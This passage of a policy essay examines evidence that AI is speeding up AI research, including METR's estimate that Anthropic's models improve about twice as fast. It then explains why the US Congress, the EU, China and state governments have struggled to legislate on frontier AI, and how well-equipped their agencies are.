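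Progress accelerates only gradually after the threshold is crossed. At a value of 1.1, a small improvement needs about seven development cycles to double in effect, even under the most favourable conditions in the model. That takes more than three and a half years with a new generation every six months, or about seven months with a new generation every month. Burtsev concludes that a company could enter the self-amplifying regime before anyone could see the acceleration in its results.

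A steep benchmark curve does not prove that AI is amplifying its own progress, because more chips and staff also speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. Amplification can also stall when a line of research runs out of good ideas, until someone finds a new one.

Several companies can also cross the threshold together when none has crossed it alone. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to an average of 0.7 further improvements at the same company and 0.4 at the other, through published papers, shared software and departing staff. Each company is below one on its own, but across both companies each improvement leads to 1.1 more. A regulator who examined the companies separately would conclude that neither was self-amplifying.

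Burtsev's model is theoretical, and its scenarios are not forecasts. Still, it gives a good reason not to write a law that takes effect only after progress has visibly accelerated. By then the recognition lag would already have used up some of the time available.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence so far on how much progress has sped up inside a frontier AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

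The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which also covers models the company has not released. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. METR's staff got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when they varied how they analysed the data, and 1.4 when they included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is too high an estimate of the change, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR settled on "around twice" and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

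All of these figures are for well-specified tasks, which a computer or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that there may be no such acceleration on "messy" tasks. The benchmarks also have fewer questions left that are hard for the models, which makes recent scores less informative.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But training compute is only part of a company's computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster will also want to buy more computing for their experiments, and that this extra computing explains much of the acceleration. In Tadepalli's model, software progress depends a little more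 on labour than on experimental computing, so doubling progress would take about 3.5 times as much labour alone, or twice as much of both. On this account, AI is responsible for less than half of the acceleration.

The disagreement is partly about how to assign credit, since the extra chips might not have been worth buying without AI to use them. But it matters for policy because a government can count chips. If experimental computing accounted for much of the progress, limiting it would slow research more than METR's 80% implies.

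*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) draws a more alarming conclusion. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling the overall pace would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers need computing as well as labour, so their labour would have to speed up by roughly the square of that amount, or four to nine times. Because faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, Cotra suggests that the required speed-up in labour is now about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

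Kwa (2026), also at METR, draws a more modest estimate from the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic. Under standard economic assumptions, that rise implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with this reasoning.

Cotra's arithmetic also shows how strong the bottlenecks already are. If researchers really work ten times as fast and progress has only doubled, most of their extra speed isn't translating into faster progress. A twelvefold gain doesn't settle whether Anthropic has passed Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold, because that depends on how many points on the index the gain took. Each point added a gain of about 15% if it took 18 points, but less than 9% if it took 30.

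*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. Readers have to take this largely on trust because Anthropic redacted details of bottlenecks, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. Growth in algorithmic efficiency inside the companies is one of the numbers Cunningham and colleagues most want, so the redactions also prevent outsiders from repeating their calculation with better data.

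Keeping these details from rivals is a reasonable aim if acceleration is dangerous, but it also means the public learns the least about the most important subjects.

In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in a private version of the document, the company considered it plausible that the speed-up had exceeded a factor of two, but thought its central estimate of just below two was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

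The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Other measurements, and what forecasters expect

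Epoch AI's index provides a check from outside the companies, but it covers only models Epoch AI can access, while METR saw scores for unreleased ones. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, with little change in pace otherwise. The unreleased models make that interpretation harder to defend.

A single change in method can also look like the start of an explosion. Before METR's assessment, Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had accelerated since 2023. Progress had moved to a faster but steady pace, best described by two straight lines, one for ordinary models and a line two to three times as steep for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's data cover only one year of the faster pace at Anthropic, which is too short to show whether this is another one-time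 increase in pace or continuing acceleration.

Part of the rise in the index comes from outside the loop. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points a year, while the recent four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute has added nine or ten. If companies could no longer get more chips and power, progress might slow even as their research became more automated.

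Forecasts differ widely. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* asked people to estimate the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, with two years bringing as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI experts gave a median of 20%, while superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

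Extrapolations from the latest data suggest that self-improvement could go fast. Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, projects from Anthropic's figures that the company's research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of 2027. Cotra calculates that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

These people are answering different questions, and some of them work for organisations with a stake in the answer. But even the superforecasters considered a threefold acceleration plausible, though unlikely. Recent speed-ups have also tended to be larger than expected. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's own staff had not expected a substantial one.

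### From speed to time

If a measure of AI capability doubles every T months and an institution takes L months to respond, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) before the institution responds.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete about half the time. A task's length is how long it would take a skilled person. METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about METR's revised figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling in less than four months. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027.

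The table shows how much a measure grows during three delays. METR took about three months to review Anthropic's February risk report, most of the draft SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, and a law could easily take 24 months from proposal to effect. The last column shows the growth if a four-month doubling time halved again, to two months.

| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
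|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 18 months | 6-fold | 23-fold | 512-fold |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 64-fold | 4,096-fold |

Doubling the pace of progress squares the growth during any given delay. A parliament can cancel out a doubled pace by halving its delay, but keeping up is much harder if the pace keeps rising. If the doubling time starts at four months and shrinks by a tenth with each doubling, a 24-month delay spans roughly 400-fold growth, compared with 64-fold if the doubling time stays at four months.

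When *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* appeared, the longest time horizon METR had measured was 12 hours, which was close to the limit of what its tests could measure. If the horizon doubled every seven months from there, a law that took 24 months would come into force when models could do tasks that take a person a little over three working weeks. If it doubled every four months, those tasks would take a person more than four months.

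Danger tends to rise in steps, so a model that can do tasks 64 times as long is not 64 times as dangerous. Models' progress from one-minute tasks to one-hour tasks was a 60-fold increase, but it changed the danger to the public fairly little. A much smaller increase could matter more if it let a model find and exploit flaws in a bank's software without help. Where the steps are depends on who can use the model and how good the defences are.

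The time horizon is also based on a success rate of about 50%, mostly on well-defined software tasks. An attacker can often tolerate failing half the time, because one success in many attempts may be enough, but someone running a power station cannot. Models may therefore be capable enough for some harmful uses years before they are reliable enough for careful, useful work. The formula estimates how outdated a law's technical assumptions could be when it takes effect, but lawmakers need separate evidence about what the new models could be used for.

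### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse imagine that all the discoveries and upheavals of the last hundred years had happened in ten. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months. President Kennedy's advisers, who changed their minds several times during the 13 days of the Cuban Missile Crisis, would have had to do so in 31 hours.

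In this scenario, technology develops ten times as fast, but people still need as much sleep and don't think or negotiate any faster. Governments took almost 25 years after Hiroshima to bring the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty into force. At ten times the pace, they would have had two and a half years, while also dealing with the end of the European empires, the contraceptive pill and the first computers.

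The usual reply is that practical constraints would slow the technology down. Drug trials take years because doctors have to wait and see what happens to patients. American factories took about four decades to switch from steam to electric motors, largely because owners had to redesign their buildings to get the benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by just 1.4% over the next three.

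Politics can slow AI too. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If AI progress keeps depending on new data centres, opposition from town councils may be one of the more effective ways to slow it, even though most council members were probably thinking about electricity bills and noise rather than the pace of AI.

These bottlenecks make a full century of progress in a decade unlikely for most of the economy, but they do much less to slow dangers that consist of software. A new way of breaking into computer networks needs no factory, clinical trial or planning permission, and criminals can copy it in minutes. Defenders are often slower. A hospital, for example, has to test a software update before installing it on machines that keep patients alive.

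Cunningham and colleagues also expect an acceleration to begin in fields such as software and mathematics, where computers can check the results. For some years, hackers and AI researchers might see rapid change like that in the decade MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, while bus drivers and nurses noticed little. A government could then take three years over a law on AI in hospitals without losing much, but a rule about who may use a powerful hacking model could be out of date after three months.

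## Why do governments struggle to pass laws on advanced AI?

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll a month earlier, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Yet Congress has passed no law on the catastrophic risks of frontier AI. As of early August, a selective list kept by the law firm Steptoe (2026) included one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

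Members of Congress have proposed many AI bills. House committees approved 11 over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with cosponsors from both parties. It would require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents and submit to independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

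The AI Incident Reporting Act, sponsored by Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous discoveries, including evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI on its own. In the most serious cases, the department would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours. Moran's office describes the bill in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*.

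Senator Chuck Grassley's 2025 AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who warn the government about a serious danger, even if their company has broken no law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers this essential because legal AI research could endanger the public. None of these three bills has become law. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and the draft leaked in October.

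Politicians face less pressure to act on AI than polls suggest. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may be thinking about jobs, children or electricity bills, and may vote on a different issue. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), AI was rarely the main issue in the November midterm campaign.

Bills to protect children have the broadest support. A Senate committee unanimously approved one such bill, on chatbots (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*). Even overwhelming support may not be enough to pass a law. In 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but it died in the House (Duball, 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*).

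### How a majority can lose

*Veto Players* (2002), by the political scientist George Tsebelis, explains how such popular proposals fail. A proposal becomes law only if every veto player prefers it to the law already in force. Tsebelis calls the set of proposals that pass this test the winset. An extra veto player can shrink the winset but never enlarge it, and the winset tends to shrink as the players' views move apart.

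Counting veto players can mislead, because a second chamber that wants the same thing as the first blocks nothing the first would have passed. The House and Senate, however, disagree on children's safety. In June 2026 the House advanced its own version of the children's safety bill without the legal duty of care that senators wanted, and the Senate did not support it.

Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) applies similar reasoning to the US Congress, where some votes need more than a simple majority. Imagine a senate of 100 members who disagree only about how strict AI rules should be. Each senator's number is the strictness they want, from 1 (almost no rules) to 100 (the strictest rules), and each prefers whichever policy is closer to their number. A bill needs 60 votes to end debate. The president wants a strictness of 20 and can veto any bill, but 67 senators can override the veto.

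Suppose the current law has a strictness of 35. Senators 36 to 100 would all like it to be slightly stricter. Their 65 votes are enough to end debate, but the president vetoes their bill and they fall two votes short of an override.

| Strictness of present law | Senators who want to change it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 67 want it stricter | They override the veto |
| 35 | 65 want it stricter | The president's veto stands |
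| 50 | 50 want it stricter, 49 looser | Neither side can end debate |
| 60 | 59 want it looser | They are one vote short of ending debate |
| 61 | 60 want it looser | They end debate and the president signs |

Any law with a strictness from 34 to 60 cannot be changed. Krehbiel calls this range the gridlock interval. The senators at its two ends are pivotal because nobody can tighten the law over a veto without senator 34's vote, or loosen it without senator 60's. If voters replaced the president with one who wanted a strictness of 80, the interval would shift to between 41 and 67 but stay just as wide.

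Krehbiel's theory predicts gridlock even when one party controls the presidency and both chambers of Congress, as the Republicans did in 2025 and 2026. But it also seems to predict that Congress would have acted on AI by now. If present law scores about 5 on a scale of strictness, then even a president whose ideal law scores 20 would prefer a bill at 30 to no change, because 30 is closer to 20 than 5 is.

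One possible explanation is that real senators' views are not spread so evenly. If 41 senators want almost no rules, they can stop any bill by refusing to end debate. Another is that the bills also deal with other disputes, so a senator who wants stricter rules might still vote against a bill that contains them. Finally, a bill may never come to a vote.

Francis Fukuyama calls a system with too many ways to block action a "vetocracy". In *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014), he argues that America's old checks and balances became much more obstructive once the parties moved apart and well-funded interest groups learned to use them. His account adds informal vetoes to the formal ones that Tsebelis and Krehbiel study. In 2024, for instance, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and a few other senators kept several AI measures out of bills that Congress had to pass, as Axios (2024) reported.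 One of these measures would have given the government's AI safety institute a basis in law. The measures had broad support in both parties and from industry, so the senators might well have lost a vote, but they only had to prevent one from being held.

Lack of time makes it hard for Congress to pass AI laws. On July 21, 2026, the House and Senate had 33 shared working days left in the year, with an election in the middle, according to Duball. In 2025, Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who had helped run the Senate's AI workshops, told Axios that getting anything through Congress in a reasonable time had become extremely difficult (*Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations*).

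### The fight over state laws

The dispute that has most complicated AI legislation is over preemption, the use of federal law to override state laws. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to the Center for American Progress. The White House and House Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. The Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House* quotes John Thune, the Senate majority leader, as saying that both sides were "kind of dug in". Congress left the moratorium out of the bill, which pleased three Republican senators whom Fox News credits with blocking the original proposal.

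Supporters of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, argue that an AI model trained in one state is used in all of them. According to Biometric Update, the White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and security, and concludes that states should not regulate it. Some supporters add that differing state laws would slow American companies down. Opponents answer that if the federal law imposed no serious duties of its own, AI would go without serious regulation at either level.

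In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft Great American AI Act. It would have created federal rules on transparency, incidents and audits in exchange for blocking state regulation of AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

A trade like this can help a bill pass if each side gets what it cares about most, but it can also give both sides a reason to vote no. Industry, labour and civil society groups objected to the draft, and the conservative Texas Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

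Bullock's reaction shows how hard it was to agree on the bargain. Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier AI, but still opposed passing it as written. The draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. No existing preemption statute uses that phrase, so nobody could be sure how many state laws it would cover. Bullock would have accepted a narrower bargain, in which federal audits and reporting rules replaced only the equivalent state ones.

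The FRONTIER Act turns one part of that draft into a formal bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill is still meant to set uniform national standards, so it faces the same dispute over state laws.

### A company at the negotiating table

The Senate came closest to a deal in September and October 2026. After a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction, Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were working on a bill that Gold described as the only one with a chance before 2027 (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). They were considering a duty of care, which would oblige companies to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof of those steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent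 Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

The talks lost momentum after about a day. By September 11 the negotiators were disagreeing over how far to go, according to Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). On September 29, Everett and Gold doubted in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

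The talks later resumed, then stopped again over disagreements with Anthropic, according to Newsquawk's summary of a Punchbowl report. The company wanted developers to publicly disclose their systems' risks. It objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions, which are court orders to stop or change what a company is doing.

If this account is right, Anthropic came close to having a veto over the bill. But the account relies on unnamed sources, and the senators could have gone ahead without the company. Perhaps they thought the bill would lose votes on both sides if the most safety-minded of the big AI companies opposed it.

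Anthropic's own draft bill caused a similar argument, but this time critics thought the bill was too weak. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and outside evaluators would not have needed a licence. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry". The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

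Companies also spend heavily on lobbying. Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill* reports that Meta spent $6.5 million and a Google company spent $3.35 million. Investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a political group that opposes most state regulation of AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports safety rules.

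Industry money doesn't fully explain why Congress hasn't acted. In September, OpenAI was urging Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules. Biometric Update reported that Anthropic supported California's frontier AI bill, while industry trade groups opposed it. The companies that most wanted Congress to override state laws haven't succeeded either. Lobbyists seem much better at stopping laws than at getting them passed, as Fukuyama's account would predict.

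Many politicians also sincerely disagree about the danger. Kight (2026) reports in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* that Thune has called the threats real and thinks Trump is "not really dug in" against guardrails. Cruz prefers light regulation and wants a bill on biological and nuclear threats. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat in the House, wants criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency to certify models.

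This range of opinion is understandable, since METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic plausibly ranges from 1.3 to 3. Two senators who care equally about public safety may want very different laws if one expects the lower figure and the other expects the higher, and changing the voting rules would not settle that disagreement.

But uncertainty about the risk is only part of the explanation. Protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report dangerous incidents would impose a fairly small burden even if the danger turned out to be small. If sincere disagreement were the main obstacle, we would expect Congress to have passed these measures first. It hasn't passed them, which suggests that lack of time, bargaining over larger packages and the ease of blocking a bill also matter a great deal.

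The midterms gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but Trump will still be president, and unless he agrees, a strict AI bill will need two-thirds of both chambers. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto threat to favour light regulation. The new majority can still hold hearings and demand documents. House Democrats are considering a select committee on AI with subpoena power, but colleagues whose committees already oversee AI may resist it, according to LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

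### Governing without Congress

While Congress has been stuck, states have acted. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which could cover automated AI research. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules on transparency and incident reporting. An Illinois law adds independent audits.

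These laws have limits. Bullock points out that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with SB 53 by publishing a short, very general document, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. In Illinois, the companies will pay their own auditors, who may compete for business by being lenient. In September 2026, Newsom signed another law, which requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models. The agency has until January 1, 2028, about two months before OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

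The president can move much faster. In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could test top models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad, to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models from everyone until July 1.

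A *Lawfare* article in October described the result as a de facto licensing system. A company may have no legal duty to seek approval, but it now knows what can happen if officials are unhappy. LaCasse reports that the White House shared an outline of the voluntary framework with a few companies but did not publish it, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy went to court to obtain a copy.

On September 29 Trump and six companies signed a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until December 31, 2026, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.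 Both deadlines fall within about four months of the signing, sooner than almost any statute could impose them. But the companies can withdraw from the accord, and the next president can ignore it.

Regulators and courts are also applying laws written for other purposes. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI that month, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press. In November, several nonprofits asked a California court to block the development of more advanced models under the state's law on unfair business practices, the Claims Journal reported.

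Consumer law works best when a product has already hurt someone who can complain. If a company uses an AI model only to build the next one, the model has no customers, and it may be far too late by the time anyone has grounds to sue.

### How Europe passed a law

The European Union has more governments to satisfy than the United States, yet it has passed a general AI law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The law needed approval from the European Parliament and from the Council, which represents the 27 member states. No single country could veto it, because the Council can pass a law of this kind with the support of at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the population.

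In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules in the EU's AI Act for the models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Together they had enough of the EU's population to block the Act, but they also needed a fourth country to join them, and they eventually accepted a compromise. An American president who objected as strongly could have blocked a similar bill alone, unless two-thirds of each chamber of Congress voted to override the veto.

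Europe also had less trouble with preemption. A main purpose of the Act was to give companies one set of rules instead of 27, so governments entered the negotiations expecting to give up some control. In the United States, people who want regulation keep disagreeing about whether to give up state control in exchange for a single set of national rules.

The Act's timetable is long. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025, and duties for providers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties, with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

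Most rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that helps choose job applicants, were also due to apply in August 2026. But the technical standards that companies needed were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

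The European Commission proposed the AI Act more than five years before it gained the power to fine the makers of general-purpose models. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every seven months, as METR originally estimated, it grew more than 500-fold in that time. The first draft had no rules for general-purpose models because ChatGPT did not yet exist. Legislators added them during the negotiations.

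The Act also exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market. A company that planned to release a model would still have to prepare for the Act's duties, but a company that used its best AI-research model only internally might have very few obligations to the Commission. Europe has managed to pass a broad AI law, but the law doesn't clearly regulate the use of AI to do AI research, which could make AI improve fastest.

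### China's shorter route

China issued several AI rules in the time Europe took to pass one law. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect about four months later, on August 15. Rules requiring labels on AI-generated content took effect just under a year after the draft was published.

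Few bodies in China can block AI rules. The Cyberspace Administration consults companies, academics and other ministries, but it does not need an elected chamber's approval, and the Communist Party can settle disputes from above. By Tsebelis's reasoning, a system with so few independent veto players should change policy quickly.

It can also change direction quickly. The 2023 draft would have made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data. After companies and scholars objected, the regulator instead required companies only to take effective steps to improve data quality.

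China has acted quickly, but it has not imposed strict control on AI research. Its 2023 measures cover generative AI services offered to the public in China and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public. Much of their content concerns what chatbots may say, including a duty to uphold "core socialist values". The government also put a comprehensive AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it off the plan for 2025. China's leaders can act fast when they agree on a goal, but they also want AI to grow rapidly.

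### Does slowness protect the public?

The case for slow lawmaking is older than the US Congress. In *Federalist* No. 62 (1788), James Madison defended a second chamber partly as a cure for "the facility and excess of law-making". A hasty law may do harm, and in Krehbiel's model, a majority that regrets a bad law may be unable to change it once it falls inside the gridlock interval.

The moratorium on state AI laws seems to support Madison's argument. If Congress had passed it in 2025, California might never have been able to enforce SB 53. The Senate's 99–1 vote to remove it was an ordinary majority decision, so it doesn't show that gridlock stopped the moratorium. The attempt a few months later is better evidence, because the White House and House leaders both wanted the moratorium and Senate resistance blocked it.

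Europe's experience also supports waiting, up to a point. If the EU had passed its 2021 proposal within a year, its new AI law would have had no rules for general-purpose models. By waiting, Congress can see what happens in California, New York and Illinois before choosing a national rule.

Waiting for more information often helps when the options will stay open, but with AI, waiting can make some choices harder. Even people who want a single national standard have reason to hurry, because each new state law gives someone else a reason to oppose federal preemption of state laws. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, makes this point in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*.

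The status quo also changes when Congress does nothing, because a law's effect can change as the world around it changes. The political scientist Jacob Hacker calls this policy drift. If the present law in the imaginary senate has a strictness of 50 but loses two points a month as new models outgrow its definitions, its effective strictness after eight months is 34. By then 66 senators want to tighten it, still too few to override the veto. They succeed only in the ninth month, and then they have to start writing the rules.

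Without a law on AI, the government can still interfere. Bullock says the officials behind the June export-control order were caught by surprise and used powers that nobody had designed for AI. The order gave Anthropic no due process. Someone who distrusts government should find this at least as worrying as a statute, which would define what officials may do and let a company challenge them.

The argument for waiting is strongest when a law would fix technical details that may soon be wrong, such as how much computing makes a model dangerous. It is much weaker for laws that require incident reports or protect whistleblowers. These would create some unnecessary paperwork if AI research speeds up less than people fear, but if it speeds up more, delaying them by a year would leave Congress dependent during that time on what the companies choose to reveal.

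## Do governments have the staff, knowledge and money to act?

Lindsey argues that gridlock cannot fully explain weak government in the United States, because Americans had the same Constitution when they built the interstate highways and landed on the Moon. Lindsey blames changes since the 1960s, in which the right came to treat government with contempt and starved it of money and staff, while the left gave citizens so many ways to challenge officials that projects stalled. Discretionary domestic spending, which Congress sets each year, fell from about 5% of GDP in the late 1970s to about 3% in 2019. Even a strong AI law would depend on agencies shaped by these changes.

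In *The Autonomous Power of the State* (1984), the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without negotiating with the rest of society, and infrastructural power is the ability to put decisions into practice throughout the country. An ancient emperor could order the execution of anyone within reach but could not have run an income tax. Leaders of a modern democracy need far more permission to act, but once they have it, the state can take tax out of nearly every pay packet.

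The June export-control order relied mostly on command. It worked because Anthropic was within the government's reach and took the models down itself. An order to keep AI research below a certain speed would need infrastructural power, because officials would have to measure that speed.

Political scientists cannot observe state capacity directly, so they estimate it. *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman, 2021) uses 21 indicators, such as how much tax a state collects and how experts rate its civil service. Its statistical model treats each indicator as a noisy measure of capacity and combines them into estimates, with margins of error, for each country and year from 1960 to 2015. Epoch AI similarly combines many benchmarks into one index. Hanson and Sigman looked for three abilities: raising revenue, keeping order by force and administering policy. The three overlap a great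 deal in the data, so one overall score captures much of the variation.

Such a score separates Denmark from Somalia very well, but it is little help in judging whether anyone in the Danish government could read the records of an AI training run.

### What an AI agency needs

Suppose again that a company discovers that its new model can run most of the company's research. A government agency needs access to information to learn of this, expertise to understand it, money for staff and computers, legal authority to order a change, and enforcement to make sure the change happens. A shortage of any one of these can waste the others. For example, excellent scientists with no legal authority would have to stay on good terms with the companies they were testing.

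Testing a frontier model takes a lot of skilled labour. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that a model's score depends on the software around it, so evaluators have to experiment to find out what the model can do. They also have to read through hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether the model passed by brute force or failed because the question was flawed.

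People who can do this work can easily earn more at companies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the government needed to attract them for short "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also employs only US citizens, according to its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This rules out many of the researchers at American AI companies.

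Enforcing export controls on chips requires people in many more places, because one person cannot check where many thousands of chips have gone. In 2023 the Commerce Department had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald.

### Four governments compared

| Body | Staff | Money | Powers over frontier models |
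|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | No public total | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years | Tests models by voluntary agreement |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Tests models by voluntary agreement |
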